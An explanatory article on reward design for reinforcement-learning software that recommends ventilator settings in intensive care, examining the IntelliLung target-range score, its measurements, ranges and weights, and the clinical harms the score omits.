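# Rewards built from clinical target ranges: choosing safe ranges and weights for vital signs

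## What a target-range reward is and how it is calculated

A target-range reward is a score between 0 and 1 that grades a patient's condition at one moment. It is the share of chosen measurements, such as blood pressure or blood pH, that lie inside ranges clinicians regard as acceptable, and some measurements can count for more than others. Researchers use these scores to build software that recommends treatments through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. The choice of measurements, ranges and weights therefore strongly influences what the software recommends. Some of these choices are based on evidence that values outside the range harm patients, while others are based on little more than convention. The calculation does not distinguish between the two, and although the ranges are usually called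 "safe ranges", they have not necessarily been proved safe.

### The patient and the measurements

The best-documented example comes from mechanical ventilation in adult intensive care. A ventilator takes over breathing for a patient who cannot breathe unaided, usually through a tube in the mouth or neck. It keeps people alive but can also injure them. Inappropriate settings are associated with organ damage, according to *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, the European Union's CORDIS page on the IntelliLung research project.

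Staff adjust the ventilator throughout the day. They choose a mode, which fixes either the volume or the pressure of each breath. They set the respiratory rate (breaths per minute) and, depending on the mode, either the tidal volume (air per breath, scaled to body size) or the driving pressure (the extra pressure that pushes each breath in). They also set the positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP (the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths and stops the small air sacs from collapsing), and the FiO2 (the percentage of oxygen in the gas, which is 21% in ordinary air). These settings involve trade-offs. For example, larger breaths clear more carbon dioxide but stretch the lung.

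Monitors and blood samples show how the patient responds. Heart rate and mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury or mmHg) describe the circulation. A finger clip shines light through the skin to estimate the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen (SpO2). A laboratory analyser finds the same percentage in a sample of arterial blood (SaO2), along with the pressure of the dissolved oxygen (PaO2). It also finds the blood's acidity (pH) and the pressure of carbon dioxide (PaCO2), which rises when breathing clears too little of the gas. Carbon dioxide forms an acid in water, so a rising PaCO2 tends to lower the pH.

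### Treatment as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning divides treatment into time steps, often one or a few hours long. The *state* is the patient's recorded data at a given step, such as vital signs, blood results, age and weight. The *action* is the treatment for that step, here a combination of ventilator settings. Each action is followed by a new state and a *reward*, a single number measuring how good the result was. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, and an *episode* is the sequence of steps for one patient from the start of ventilation to its end.

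The aim is a policy with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, three hours that score 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give a return of 0.5 + 0.7425 + 0.9801, or about 2.22. A discount factor near 1 gives substantial weight to rewards many hours ahead, and lowering it shifts the policy's priority toward the next few hours.

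A reinforcement learning program cannot be allowed to learn by trying bad treatments on patients. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) notes that most clinical work, in a field that also includes HIV care, sepsis and insulin dosing, relies on past records instead. This is called *offline* reinforcement learning, and its main difficulty is that the records contain only what clinicians did. A typical algorithm estimates a Q-value for each state and action, which is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. If clinicians rarely or never used a setting in a given state, the estimate has almost no data behind it and can be far too high. The policy then picks that setting because it looks best. One remedy, conservative Q-learning, deliberately lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions.

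The same gap in the data makes a finished policy hard to judge. *Off-policy evaluation* uses past records to estimate what return a new policy would have earned. A common method, fitted Q evaluation, starts with a guess at the value of each action in each state. For each recorded hour, it adds the reward that followed to the discounted value, under the current guess, of the action the new policy would take in the next hour. It then refits the guess to these sums and repeats. The policy's estimated return is the average value at the start of the episodes.

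That estimate is in units of the reward. Under a target-range reward, a higher estimate means, if it is accurate, that more of the weighted measurements would stay in range for more of the time. The method cannot estimate whether more patients would live unless the reward also includes survival.

### Why designers want a score at every step

Survival is the outcome most people care about, but a reward for it arrives only once per patient, at the end. Such a reward is called *sparse*, and it gives the algorithm very little to learn from. This is partly why Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added an intermediate reward for improving vital signs to DeepVent, their system for promoting survival at 90 days.

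A reward for survival gives only one signal per episode of ventilation and doesn't show which decisions mattered. The IntelliLung data contain 12,951 episodes totalling 1,252,505 hours, so that signal covers about 97 hourly decisions in an average episode. A patient may die after excellent ventilation or survive poor ventilation, because the underlying illness and other treatments also affect the outcome. Discounting weakens the signal further. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of an average episode counts for about 38% of its face value in the first hour, and a reward at the end of a two-week stay counts for about 3%.

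A score for every hour removes much of this difficulty. If a change of settings at ten o'clock brings the carbon dioxide back into range by eleven, the reward follows within the hour. But the hourly score doesn't directly measure what the patient wants. It is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for survival or recovery, and a policy can score very well on it without helping the patient much. How serious this problem is depends on how well each range tracks actual harm.

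### The formula

Yousuf, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, a paper they posted in 2025 and published in March 2026, use the plainest version of the score. Prasad and colleagues had used a smoother one, with sigmoid curves, as early as 2017. For each of seven measurements the IntelliLung team set a lower limit, an upper limit and a weight. The score at time step *t* is

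$$r_{\text{range},t} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i \,\mathbf{1}[x_{i,t} \text{ in range } i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i}$$

Here *x* is the measured value, *w* is its weight, and the bold **1** is an indicator that equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds up the weights of the measurements that are in range, and the denominator adds up all the weights, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 however many measurements the designer includes.

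The table gives the ranges and weights from the 2025 version of the paper. The second column shows the span of values in the study's records, and the last two columns work through an example with an invented patient.

| Measurement | Span in the records | Safe range | Weight | Example patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pH | 6–8 | 7.3–7.45 | 2 | 7.26 | 0 |
| MAP (mmHg) | 30–200 | 60–109 | 1 | 72 | 1 |
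| PaO2 (mmHg) | 20–600 | 55–80 | 2 | 68 | 2 |
| SaO2 (%) | 40–100 | 88–96 | 2 | 92 | 2 |
| PaCO2 (mmHg) | 20–100 | 28–55 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 20–200 | 70–109 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| SpO2 (%) | 30–100 | 88–96 | 2 | 93 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **12** | | **10** |

This patient's blood is slightly too acidic and everything else is in range, so the score is 10/12, or 0.83. If the pH recovers to 7.31 in the next hour and nothing else changes, the score rises to 1. If the pH instead falls to 7.05, which is a medical emergency, the score stays at 0.83.

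With these weights the score can take only thirteen values, from 0/12 to 12/12, and very different patients can have the same score. Suppose a second patient has a normal pH but a MAP of 45 and a heart rate of 140. Blood pressure and heart rate each have a weight of 1, so this patient also scores 10/12. Most clinicians would be much more alarmed by the second patient than by the first. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the total weight of the limits crossed, not on how far they are crossed or in what combination.

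The ranges are treatment targets for people on ventilators, not normal values. In these patients, a high oxygen reading often means that the machine is delivering more oxygen than they need. A healthy adult breathing ordinary air might have a PaO2 of 95 mmHg and an oxygen saturation of 98%. All three oxygen readings would be above their upper limits, so the adult would score 6/12, or 5/12 with a resting heart rate of 60. Using the same table for patients who breathe on their own would therefore penalise healthy readings.

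### The study behind the numbers

Yousuf and colleagues used three public collections of intensive-care records: MIMIC-IV and eICU from the United States, and HiRID from Switzerland. They included 12,572 adults who had spent at least four hours on a ventilator (1,538 from MIMIC-IV, 5,678 from eICU and 5,356 from HiRID). More than half of the ventilation hours come from eICU. The team trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, with no patient in both parts.

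They cut each episode into one-hour steps and began a new episode after any gap of six hours or more in the ventilator data. When an hour had several readings of the same quantity, they preferred some measurement methods over others and took the median if more than one reading was left. When an hour had no reading, they carried the last one forward.

These details affect the reward. Four of the seven measurements (pH, PaO2, SaO2 and PaCO2) come from arterial blood, which staff typically sample every few hours. These four account for 8 of the 12 points, so for many hours up to two thirds of the score may describe the patient's earlier condition. If a change of settings helps or hurts the patient, that part of the score won't reflect it until the next sample. Using the median can also hide brief changes in the monitor readings, such as a ten-minute collapse in blood pressure during an otherwise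 steady hour. The team also excluded patients who had no recorded values for one or more required variables, which probably biases the data towards patients whom staff were watching closely.

The state in the study consists of about 25 values, including the seven in the reward. The action covers six ventilator settings: mode, respiratory rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and FiO2. Earlier systems handled two or three. Some of the settings are continuous, and researchers had usually divided them into bins. Six binned settings make 18,144 possible combinations, according to PaperNotes' *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, a secondhand and apparently machine-written summary of the paper's revised version. The team tried two ways of handling this. One kept the bins, discarded combinations that clinicians had never used and estimated the value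 of each setting separately. The other let the algorithm choose exact values for the continuous settings and a category for the mode, hence "hybrid actions" in the title.

The 2025 results show why off-policy estimates need care. Fitted Q evaluation gave the clinicians' own practice a value of −8.83 and three learned policies better values of −6.90, −5.42 and −3.02. (The totals are negative because the full reward also penalizes time on the ventilator.) The team also measured *coverage*, which is how closely the recommended settings resemble what clinicians had done with similar patients. Lower figures mean less familiar recommendations. Coverage was −0.38 for the policy valued at −6.90 and −38.13 for the one valued at −3.02. The policy with the largest estimated improvement therefore strays furthest from the data, which makes its estimate the least trustworthy, and the researchers warn that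 fitted Q evaluation can overestimate a policy's value in such cases. They judged that clinicians would be most likely to adopt the cautious policy, valued at −6.90.

All of these results are retrospective. No patient received treatment on the software's advice, and the team calls for prospective and randomised trials before anyone credits the software with a benefit. This is normal in the field. Kondrup and colleagues also rely on fitted Q evaluation for their finding that DeepVent outperforms physicians. Liu (2024) and co-workers estimated that individually tailored settings would lower hospital mortality, and they too asked for prospective trials to check the estimate.

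### Later versions and the bedside study

The conference version of the IntelliLung paper appeared on 14 March 2026. According to PaperNotes, it keeps the seven measurements and the 12,572 patients, and experts from several hospitals chose the parameters and weights through a Delphi process. Specialists in a Delphi process answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until they roughly agree. If PaperNotes is right, the parameters and weights reflect agreement among specialists rather than one engineer's guess, but specialists can agree on a convention as easily as on a known harm. The revised paper also measures coverage with a different model, so the coverage figures above are not comparable with the newer ones.

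The project has moved into hospitals. A CORDIS progress report to February 2024 describes a first phase of retrospective analysis, meant to refine the algorithm before clinical study. The next phase began on 25 May 2025, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, a copy of the trial registration. The sponsor, Technische Universität Dresden, plans to enrol 530 patients at five sites in Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. The study was still recruiting when the registration was last updated on 17 April 2026. Decentrialz's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit* gives its total length as 131 weeks, so it would end in late 2027.

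This observational study mainly examines how closely the settings that staff choose match those the system recommends. Huhle, Koch and colleagues explain in *IntelliLung* that the software only advises, and clinicians can accept or reject each suggestion. A close match would suggest that the recommendations look sensible to experienced staff, but it would not show whether patients do better with a PaO2 below 80 mmHg or whether pH should have twice the weight of blood pressure. A poor match would be even harder to interpret, because either the staff or the system could be wrong.

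### What the formula leaves open

The calculation takes one line, and almost everything of consequence happens before it. A designer who adopts it has to settle, roughly in this order:

1. Which measurements to count, given that some overlap (SpO2 and SaO2 estimate the same quantity) and that anything left out of the sum earns nothing.
2. Where each range begins and ends, and for which patients.
3. Whether trials have shown that holding patients inside those limits helps them, or only that patients who stay inside tend to be less ill.
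4. What a weight of 2 means: twice the danger, twice the confidence in the reading, or simply "important".
5. How the score should behave at the limits, where a pH of 7.29 now costs as much as a pH of 6.9.
6. How to combine the hourly score with survival and time on the ventilator.
7. How to find out whether the recommendations would change if the numbers were slightly different.
8. Whether to fix the numbers by hand at all, when it may be possible to learn an objective from clinicians' decisions or to keep several objectives apart.

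## Choosing which measurements to count

A measurement should meet four conditions before it enters the score. Values outside its target range should be associated with harm to the patient. The software's available actions should be able to improve or worsen it. Staff or monitors should record it often enough for the hourly score to describe the current hour. It should also add information that the other measurements lack.

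On harm, Yousuf and colleagues point to studies in which deaths were more common at both low and high PaO2, and to the link between abnormal blood pH and organ failure. Associations like these justify a place on the shortlist, though they don't prove that correcting the number helps. The other three conditions depend on the setting. For the seven IntelliLung measurements they come out roughly like this:

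| Measurement | Weight | How often a new value arrives | Effect of the ventilator settings | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaO2 | 2 | Every few hours | Strong, through FiO2 and PEEP | SaO2, SpO2 |
| SaO2 | 2 | Every few hours | Strong, through FiO2 and PEEP | PaO2, SpO2 |
| SpO2 | 2 | Continuously | Strong, through FiO2 and PEEP | PaO2, SaO2 |
| PaCO2 | 2 | Every few hours | Strong, through rate and breath size | Partly pH |
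| pH | 2 | Every few hours | Strong, through carbon dioxide | Partly PaCO2 |
| MAP | 1 | Several times an hour or more | Weak, though high PEEP can lower it | Little |
| Heart rate | 1 | Continuously | Weak and indirect | Little |

MAP and heart rate meet the second condition least well. Staff mostly correct blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure, such as noradrenaline), and neither is among the six actions. If a nurse starts noradrenaline and MAP is back in range within an hour, the reward is credited to the ventilator settings in use at the time. MAP still belongs in the score because high PEEP raises the pressure in the chest and can slow the return of blood to the heart. Without MAP, a policy could raise PEEP to improve the oxygen readings without losing any reward if blood pressure fell.

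### Oxygenation counted three times

PaO2, SaO2 and SpO2 together account for 6 of the 12 weight units, while MAP and heart rate together account for 2. Half of the score therefore depends on three oxygenation readings that usually rise and fall together.

The reason is the oxygen dissociation curve, which relates the pressure of oxygen in the blood to the percentage of haemoglobin that carries it. The curve climbs steeply at low pressures and flattens once the haemoglobin is nearly full. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* reprints an equation by Brown and colleagues for converting saturation to pressure. With *p* for PaO2 in mmHg and *S* for saturation as a fraction, it rearranges to

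$$p^3 + 150\,p = 23{,}400 \cdot \frac{S}{1-S}$$

The next table applies it to a patient whose finger clip and blood sample agree.

| Saturation | PaO2 from the equation | Oxygen points (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 53 mmHg | 0 |
| 89% | 57 mmHg | 6 |
| 92% | 64 mmHg | 6 |
| 95% | 76 mmHg | 6 |
| 97% | 91 mmHg | 0 |
| 99% | 132 mmHg | 0 |

On this curve, a PaO2 range of 55–80 mmHg corresponds to a saturation range of 88.2–95.7%, nearly the same as the 88–96% that the table sets for SaO2 and SpO2. The three indicators change together except in two saturation ranges, each a few tenths of a percentage point wide. A fall in saturation from 89% to 87% lowers the reward by 6 points, while a fall in MAP from 65 to 40 mmHg lowers it by 1.

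ARDSNet's *Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Summary* (2008) is a one-page card from an American trial network for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe inflammation of the lungs). Its oxygen goal is "PaO2 55-80 mmHg or SpO2 88-95%". Clinicians can meet this goal with either measurement, whereas the IntelliLung score counts it up to three times.

Readings from real patients don't follow the curve exactly. In *Limitations of SpO2 / FiO2-ratio for classification and monitoring*, SpO2 differed from SaO2 by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a spread of 2.1 points, so near a limit the clip and laboratory readings will often fall on opposite sides. The PaO2 at a given saturation also varies with blood acidity. *Peripheral Oxygen Saturation Targets and Hyperoxemia in Critical Care* (Delgado, Fritze and colleagues, 2026) analysed 717,064 paired readings from 21,406 patients in Zurich.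 At an SaO2 of 99%, the median PaO2 was 126 mmHg when the blood pH was normal and 154.5 mmHg when the blood was acidic. At 100%, the medians were 220.5 and 258 mmHg.

PaO2 adds information to SpO2 mostly on the flat part of the curve, where the haemoglobin is saturated but the pressure can keep rising. The IntelliLung table doesn't use that information, because a PaO2 of 105 and a PaO2 of 400 both score zero, as do the saturations that go with them. At lower saturations, PaO2 closely tracks SpO2. *Non-invasive Measurement of Pulmonary Gas Exchange Efficiency* reports that a PaO2 calculated from an SpO2 of 94% or less is within 5 mmHg of the true value.

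The repetition also affects which correction earns the most reward. More than half of the ventilated patients in the Zurich study had a median PaO2 above 120 mmHg. For patients like these, turning down the oxygen can recover up to 6 points, more than any other correction. The reward would strongly favor turning it down even if each oxygen range had only a modest weight on its own.

Overlap is less of a problem in the state than in the reward. An algorithm can learn to ignore a repeated input, but the reward formula adds every listed term, including repeated ones. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) found that arterial oxygen pressure was among the most influential inputs to their policy, while SpO2 ranked fairly low. They suggest that SpO2 may have ranked low because it correlates closely with the other measurements.

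A designer could merge the three oxygen measurements into a single item that uses the blood sample when it is fresh and the finger clip otherwise. With a weight of 2, oxygenation would then make up a quarter of the score (2 of 8 units). If clinicians think it deserves half, they can give the item a weight of 6 and explain why. Yousuf and colleagues list their weights but don't say whether the physicians intended oxygenation to make up half of the total.

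The same question applies, though less strongly, to PaCO2 and pH. Retained carbon dioxide makes the blood acidic, so a single problem can lose 4 points. But kidney failure and shock can also lower the pH while PaCO2 stays normal, which is a fair reason to keep both.

### Blood gases that are hours old

Arterial samples cause the patient some distress, so staff space them out. When the last value is carried forward between samples, an old result keeps raising or lowering the reward until the next one replaces it.

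Suppose a blood sample at six o'clock shows a PaO2 of 50 mmHg and an SaO2 of 85%, and only the three oxygen readings are out of range. The score is 6/12. Staff raise the FiO2, and by seven oxygenation is good. The finger clip registers the change, which raises the score to 8/12, where it stays until the next blood sample at ten. The score then rises to 12/12, and the four extra points go to the settings in use just before ten instead of the settings that solved the problem at six.

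The opposite error is more dangerous. If a patient stops clearing enough carbon dioxide soon after a blood sample with good results, PaCO2 can rise to 75 mmHg and pH can drop to 7.15 without changing the score for hours. The finger clip may not reveal the problem either, because extra oxygen can keep the saturation normal. Staff often take an unscheduled sample when a patient looks worse, which shortens some of these gaps but also makes the delay depend on how worried they are.

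Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, built their reward without blood samples. Their system advises on ventilation as surgical patients wake from anaesthesia, which took about eight minutes on average. The reward uses signals that monitors supply throughout that period: SpO2, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, airway pressure and the time without breathing, detected from carbon dioxide in the exhaled gas. This works for a short episode in which the main dangers appear on a monitor, but it would be a poor fit for a week in intensive care, where pH and PaCO2 matter a great deal.

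Prasad and colleagues kept the blood gases and estimated the missing values with a Gaussian process. This method treats each signal as a smooth hidden curve plus random measurement noise:

$$v = f(t) + \varepsilon$$

A function called a kernel sets how similar values at two times should be. Readings ten minutes apart constrain each other strongly, and readings a day apart hardly at all. The team modelled 12 signals jointly, so the kernel also describes how the signals vary together, and frequent readings of one can help estimate another between its samples. For each patient, they fitted the kernel to the recorded values and used the most likely curve to estimate values every 10 minutes. For signals with discrete values, such as the ventilator mode or sedation score, they still carried the last value forward.

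In the example above, the joint model would probably start to raise the estimated PaO2 soon after six, when the finger-clip readings improved. The model has two drawbacks. First, its estimate for eight o'clock uses all of the patient's readings, including the ten o'clock sample. This is acceptable for calculating rewards from old records, but a policy trained on such estimates as its *state* would rely on information that nobody has at the bedside. Second, the model gives only the most likely value, without its uncertainty, so an estimated pH of 7.31 earns full credit even if the true value could easily be 7.26. A designer could instead award points in proportion to the probability that the value is in range. With an estimate of 7.31 and a standard deviation of 0.05, that probability is about 0.58, so pH would earn 1.2 of its 2 points.

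A cruder remedy is to drop a value from both the numerator and the denominator once it is, say, two hours old. The score then reflects only recent readings, but the measurements it includes change from hour to hour. When only the monitor readings are recent, the remaining weights add up to 4, and SpO2 accounts for half of that total.

None of these methods can recover an event that began and ended between readings. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tightening the safety condition at each check. Under its assumptions, a strict enough condition at the checks keeps the patient within the true limits between them with high probability. By the same reasoning, a value close to the limit of a target range deserves less confidence the longer the wait until the next reading.

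### Values that treatment holds in range

The reward gives one point for a MAP of 70 mmHg whether the patient maintains it unaided or needs a high dose of noradrenaline, even though the second patient is much sicker. Yousuf and colleagues include vasopressors in the state, so the algorithm can learn that patients who need high doses tend to do worse later, but the reward for the current hour is the same for both patients.

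A score that counts MAP but not the noradrenaline dose can hide harm from the ventilator. If a policy raises PEEP and the blood pressure falls, a nurse may increase the noradrenaline until MAP is back at 70. If this happens within the hour, the score may not change, even though the patient now needs more of a drug that has its own risks.

The meaning of a PaO2 reading depends on how much oxygen the patient is receiving. Clinicians grade ARDS by dividing PaO2 by FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas. UCSF Hospital Handbook's *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* classifies a ratio of 200–300 mmHg as mild, 100–200 as moderate and 100 or less as severe. A PaO2 of 68 mmHg on 40% oxygen gives a ratio of 170, which is moderate. The same PaO2 on pure oxygen gives 68, which is severe. The IntelliLung table gives both patients full marks for PaO2.

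Using the ratio in the score would separate them. The ratio can also be calculated hourly by using SpO2 in place of PaO2. *Risk stratification using SpO2/FiO2 and PEEP at initial ARDS diagnosis* found that the two ratios correlate strongly, with one accounting for about 68% of the variation in the other. But when the FiO2 is itself an action, lowering it can raise the ratio even as the patient's saturation falls. For example, a patient with a saturation of 92% on 30% oxygen has a ratio of 307. Cutting the oxygen to 21% might drop the saturation to 80%, yet the ratio would rise to 381. A designer who rewards the ratio therefore needs a separate lower limit on saturation.

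For blood pressure, the simplest adjustment is to reduce the MAP point as the vasopressor dose rises, for instance to half a point at a dose that clinicians consider high. This suits software that controls only the ventilator, because the reward then reflects drops in blood pressure that PEEP causes and the vasopressor would otherwise mask. If the software also chooses the drug dose, the same deduction could discourage it from treating a patient in shock, so the loss from leaving MAP out of range would have to be clearly larger than the deduction.

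### When the finger clip reads too high

Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure SpO2, overestimate saturation more often in patients with darker skin. At the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings of 92–96% with blood samples taken within ten minutes. The true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% of those for White patients. In records from 178 other American hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. A later study of more than 26,000 patients, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, also found this undetected low oxygen significantly more often in Black patients after adjusting for other differences. Patients with it later have more organ failure and higher hospital mortality.

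The records from the 178 hospitals come from eICU, which supplies more than half of IntelliLung's ventilation hours. The error is therefore likely to be in the training data.

If a patient has a clip reading of 93% but a true saturation of 86%, a fresh blood sample would put SaO2 and PaO2 out of range, and the patient would get only 2 of the 6 oxygen points. Between samples, the patient keeps all 6 if the last one was normal. This is the best argument for counting a blood measurement alongside the clip, but it depends on how recent the sample is. The state includes neither race nor skin tone, so the policy can detect an inflated clip reading only from a gap between SpO2 and SaO2. If the policy learns to lower the oxygen until the clip reads 89 or 90%, patients with inflated readings will be at the greatest risk.

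Raising the lower limit for SpO2 would only partly help. The studies found the hidden oxygen deficits at readings of 92–96%, so a limit of 92% would miss them, and a higher limit would lead to unnecessary oxygen for patients whose readings are accurate. A separate range for each racial group would be crude, because self-reported race is a poor guide to skin colour and most Black patients with readings of 92–96% did not have a hidden deficit. Correcting each reading by the most recent difference between the patient's clip reading and blood sample is more promising, but it is unclear how stable that difference is over time.

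In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people and a wider range of skin tones. Better devices would help future patients, but they can't correct the eICU readings, which date from 2014 and 2015.

### Harms that the score omits

The main omission from the IntelliLung range score is lung injury. Yousuf and colleagues describe it as a central danger of ventilation and note that guidelines limit tidal volume, respiratory rate and airway pressure to prevent it. The score's seven measurements include none of these three, although tidal volume and airway pressure are both in the state.

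If about 2 ml/kg of each breath never reaches the parts of the lung that exchange gas, then 28 breaths a minute of 6 ml/kg clear the same amount of carbon dioxide as 14 breaths of 10 ml/kg. Both patterns would produce similar blood gases and the same score, but the larger breaths stretch the lung far more. Larger breaths can even raise the score. If gentle ventilation leaves PaCO2 at 60 mmHg and pH at 7.27, the patient loses 4 points, which larger breaths would restore. Resident 360, a teaching resource for junior doctors, advises that in ARDS it can be better to tolerate some excess carbon dioxide, and that aiming for normal oxygen levels may do more harm, often because of the high PEEP required.

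The full IntelliLung reward accounts for some lung injury indirectly by penalising time on the ventilator, since patients with injured lungs tend to need ventilation for longer. That signal is slow and also reflects everything else that delays recovery. Lee and colleagues included a direct signal, a penalty when peak airway pressure rises 20% above its starting value.

Sedation is an even clearer case, because Prasad and colleagues let their policy choose it. Every 10 minutes, the policy picks one of four sedation levels and decides whether the patient should be on the ventilator. The reward rises when vital signs are steady and within range, and falls with time on the ventilator. It has no term for sedation itself, although their paper links over-sedation to delirium, drug dependence, pneumonia and death. Since sedatives can also slow a racing heart and rapid breathing, a heavier dose may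 improve the vital-signs part of the score. The penalty for ventilator time discourages heavy sedation, because a deeply sedated patient is harder to take off the machine, but the penalty is the same whether the patient is comfortable and alert or unconscious.

Neither reward includes pain or the burden of treatment. Sedated patients often can't report pain, and the signs staff look for, such as grimacing, may be missing from the data. A policy that changes several settings every hour can score as high as one that leaves a stable patient alone, although each change takes a nurse's time.

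Adding a reward term for every harm would dilute the other terms and require a new range and weight each time. Some harms are better handled by restricting the actions the policy can choose. Yousuf and colleagues did this in part by discarding combinations of settings that clinicians had never used, which left 1,870. They acknowledge that the policy can still choose unsafe settings that clinicians did use. A fixed limit on tidal volume or airway pressure would remove many of those, and the policy could not exceed it to improve the oxygen reading.

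## Choosing the limits of each safe range

Yousuf and colleagues set the IntelliLung ranges with experienced physicians but give no source for any individual limit. That is normal for the field. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reward design for clinical software, describes the usual choice of parameters and weights as largely ad hoc.

Published limits for most vital signs are easy to find, and a designer will probably borrow them. But these limits were meant for other purposes, such as describing healthy adults, predicting deaths or deciding when to call a doctor. A limit that works well for its original purpose may still be a poor target for treatment.

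### Where published limits come from

A laboratory *reference interval* is the range that holds the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. With seven independent measurements, about 30% of healthy people would have at least one result out of range (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). An unusual value isn't necessarily dangerous, and the interval doesn't account for the burden of bringing a sick patient back inside it.

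APACHE II (Knaus, Draper and colleagues, 1985) is one of the most common severity scores, which grade how ill a patient is. It combines 12 measurements with the patient's age and earlier health. Across 5,815 intensive-care admissions at 13 hospitals, the total score closely tracked the risk of dying in hospital. Each measurement has a band of values that adds no points. The study tested the total, which can predict death well even if one of these bands is in the wrong place, so the results don't establish that each band is a safe range. Staff also score only the worst value from a 24-hour period, whereas the IntelliLung reward grades every hour.

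Designers of a ward alarm score have to consider the staff's workload as well as the patient's condition. Nurses in British hospitals use one called NEWS2 to decide when to call for help. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the working party chose the points from hospital data, the normal ranges in older scores and group discussion. It then checked how well the total predicted cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within 24 hours. In the 2017 revision, the College stopped treating one extreme reading as equal to a total of 5 points, because that rule would have raised the workload by 40% and caught only 3% more bad outcomes. A reward doesn't involve this trade-off, because calculating it adds no work for staff. NEWS2 gives no points for a systolic blood pressure of 215 mmHg. Few doctors would call that safe, but patients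 with that reading presumably seldom collapse within a day.

Prasad and colleagues took their limits from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, who use them to judge whether a patient is ready for *extubation*, the removal of the breathing tube. The patient's heart rate should be at most 130, the respiratory rate at most 30, the pH at least 7.3 and the SpO2 at least 88%. The ventilator should be supplying no more than 50% oxygen and a PEEP of no more than 8 cmH2O. Each limit has only one side because clinicians use these limits to identify patients who would struggle without the ventilator. A heart rate of 128 doesn't rule out extubation, but it isn't a value to aim for. Their reward formula takes both a minimum and a maximum for each vital sign, so a designer who starts from a checklist like this has to find the missing limits elsewhere.

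A trial protocol keeps treatment uniform across hospitals so that researchers can compare the one thing they vary. The ARDS Network's best-known trial compared breaths of 12 and 6 ml/kg. Both groups had the same oxygen goal, so the result can't show whether that goal was right. OpenAnesthesia's *Lung protection ventilation* lists the patients the trial excluded, including those with severe chronic respiratory disease, neuromuscular disease, raised pressure inside the skull, marked obesity or extensive burns. The IntelliLung data, however, cover nearly any adult who spent four hours on a ventilator.

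The limits change with the purpose, even on a single card. The lower limits on the ARDSNet card are a PaO2 of 55 mmHg or an SpO2 of 88% during ventilation, but 60 mmHg and 90% for a trial of unassisted breathing.

Printed limits also spread by copying. The Ranger Medic Handbook's *ARDSnet Vent Settings* (2025), a page from a field guide for military medics, repeats the network's oxygen goal unchanged. If a designer finds the same range in five documents, it may still come from a single source.

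Guidelines are the most suitable source of limits for a reward, because their committees set treatment targets and usually grade the evidence for each. International sepsis guidelines, for example, have long recommended an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg for patients on vasopressors. But a guideline usually addresses one disease, and many of its targets have no upper limit.

### The IntelliLung ranges beside published limits

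In the next table, the ranges that score zero points come from Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System* for APACHE II and from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) for NEWS2. The figures for healthy adults are common textbook values, which vary slightly between laboratories.

| Measurement | IntelliLung | Healthy adults | APACHE II, 0 points | NEWS2, 0 points | Pennsylvania extubation | ARDSNet goal |
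|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 70–109 | 60–100 | 70–109 | 51–90 | ≤130 | – |
| MAP (mmHg) | 60–109 | 70–100 | 70–109 | – | – | – |
| SpO2 (%) | 88–96 | 95–100 | – | ≥96 (88–92 for some lung patients) | ≥88 | 88–95 |
| PaO2 (mmHg) | 55–80 | 80–100 | >70 | – | – | 55–80 |
| PaCO2 (mmHg) | 28–55 | 35–45 | – | – | – | – |
| pH | 7.30–7.45 | 7.35–7.45 | 7.33–7.49 | – | ≥7.3 | 7.30–7.45 |

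The IntelliLung heart-rate range matches the APACHE II band at both ends. The upper MAP limit also matches, but the lower one is 60 instead of 70. An upper limit of 109 is slightly odd for a range, but it makes sense in a points table where the next band starts at 110. According to Medical Algorithms' *APACHE Score*, the original APACHE score had a zero-point band of 70 to 110 for both measurements, so the numbers are older than APACHE II.

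The PaO2 and pH ranges match ARDSNet's goals exactly, and the SpO2 range is one percentage point wider at the top. The PaCO2 range of 28–55 mmHg matches nothing in the table. ARDSNet has no goal for carbon dioxide and manages it through pH.

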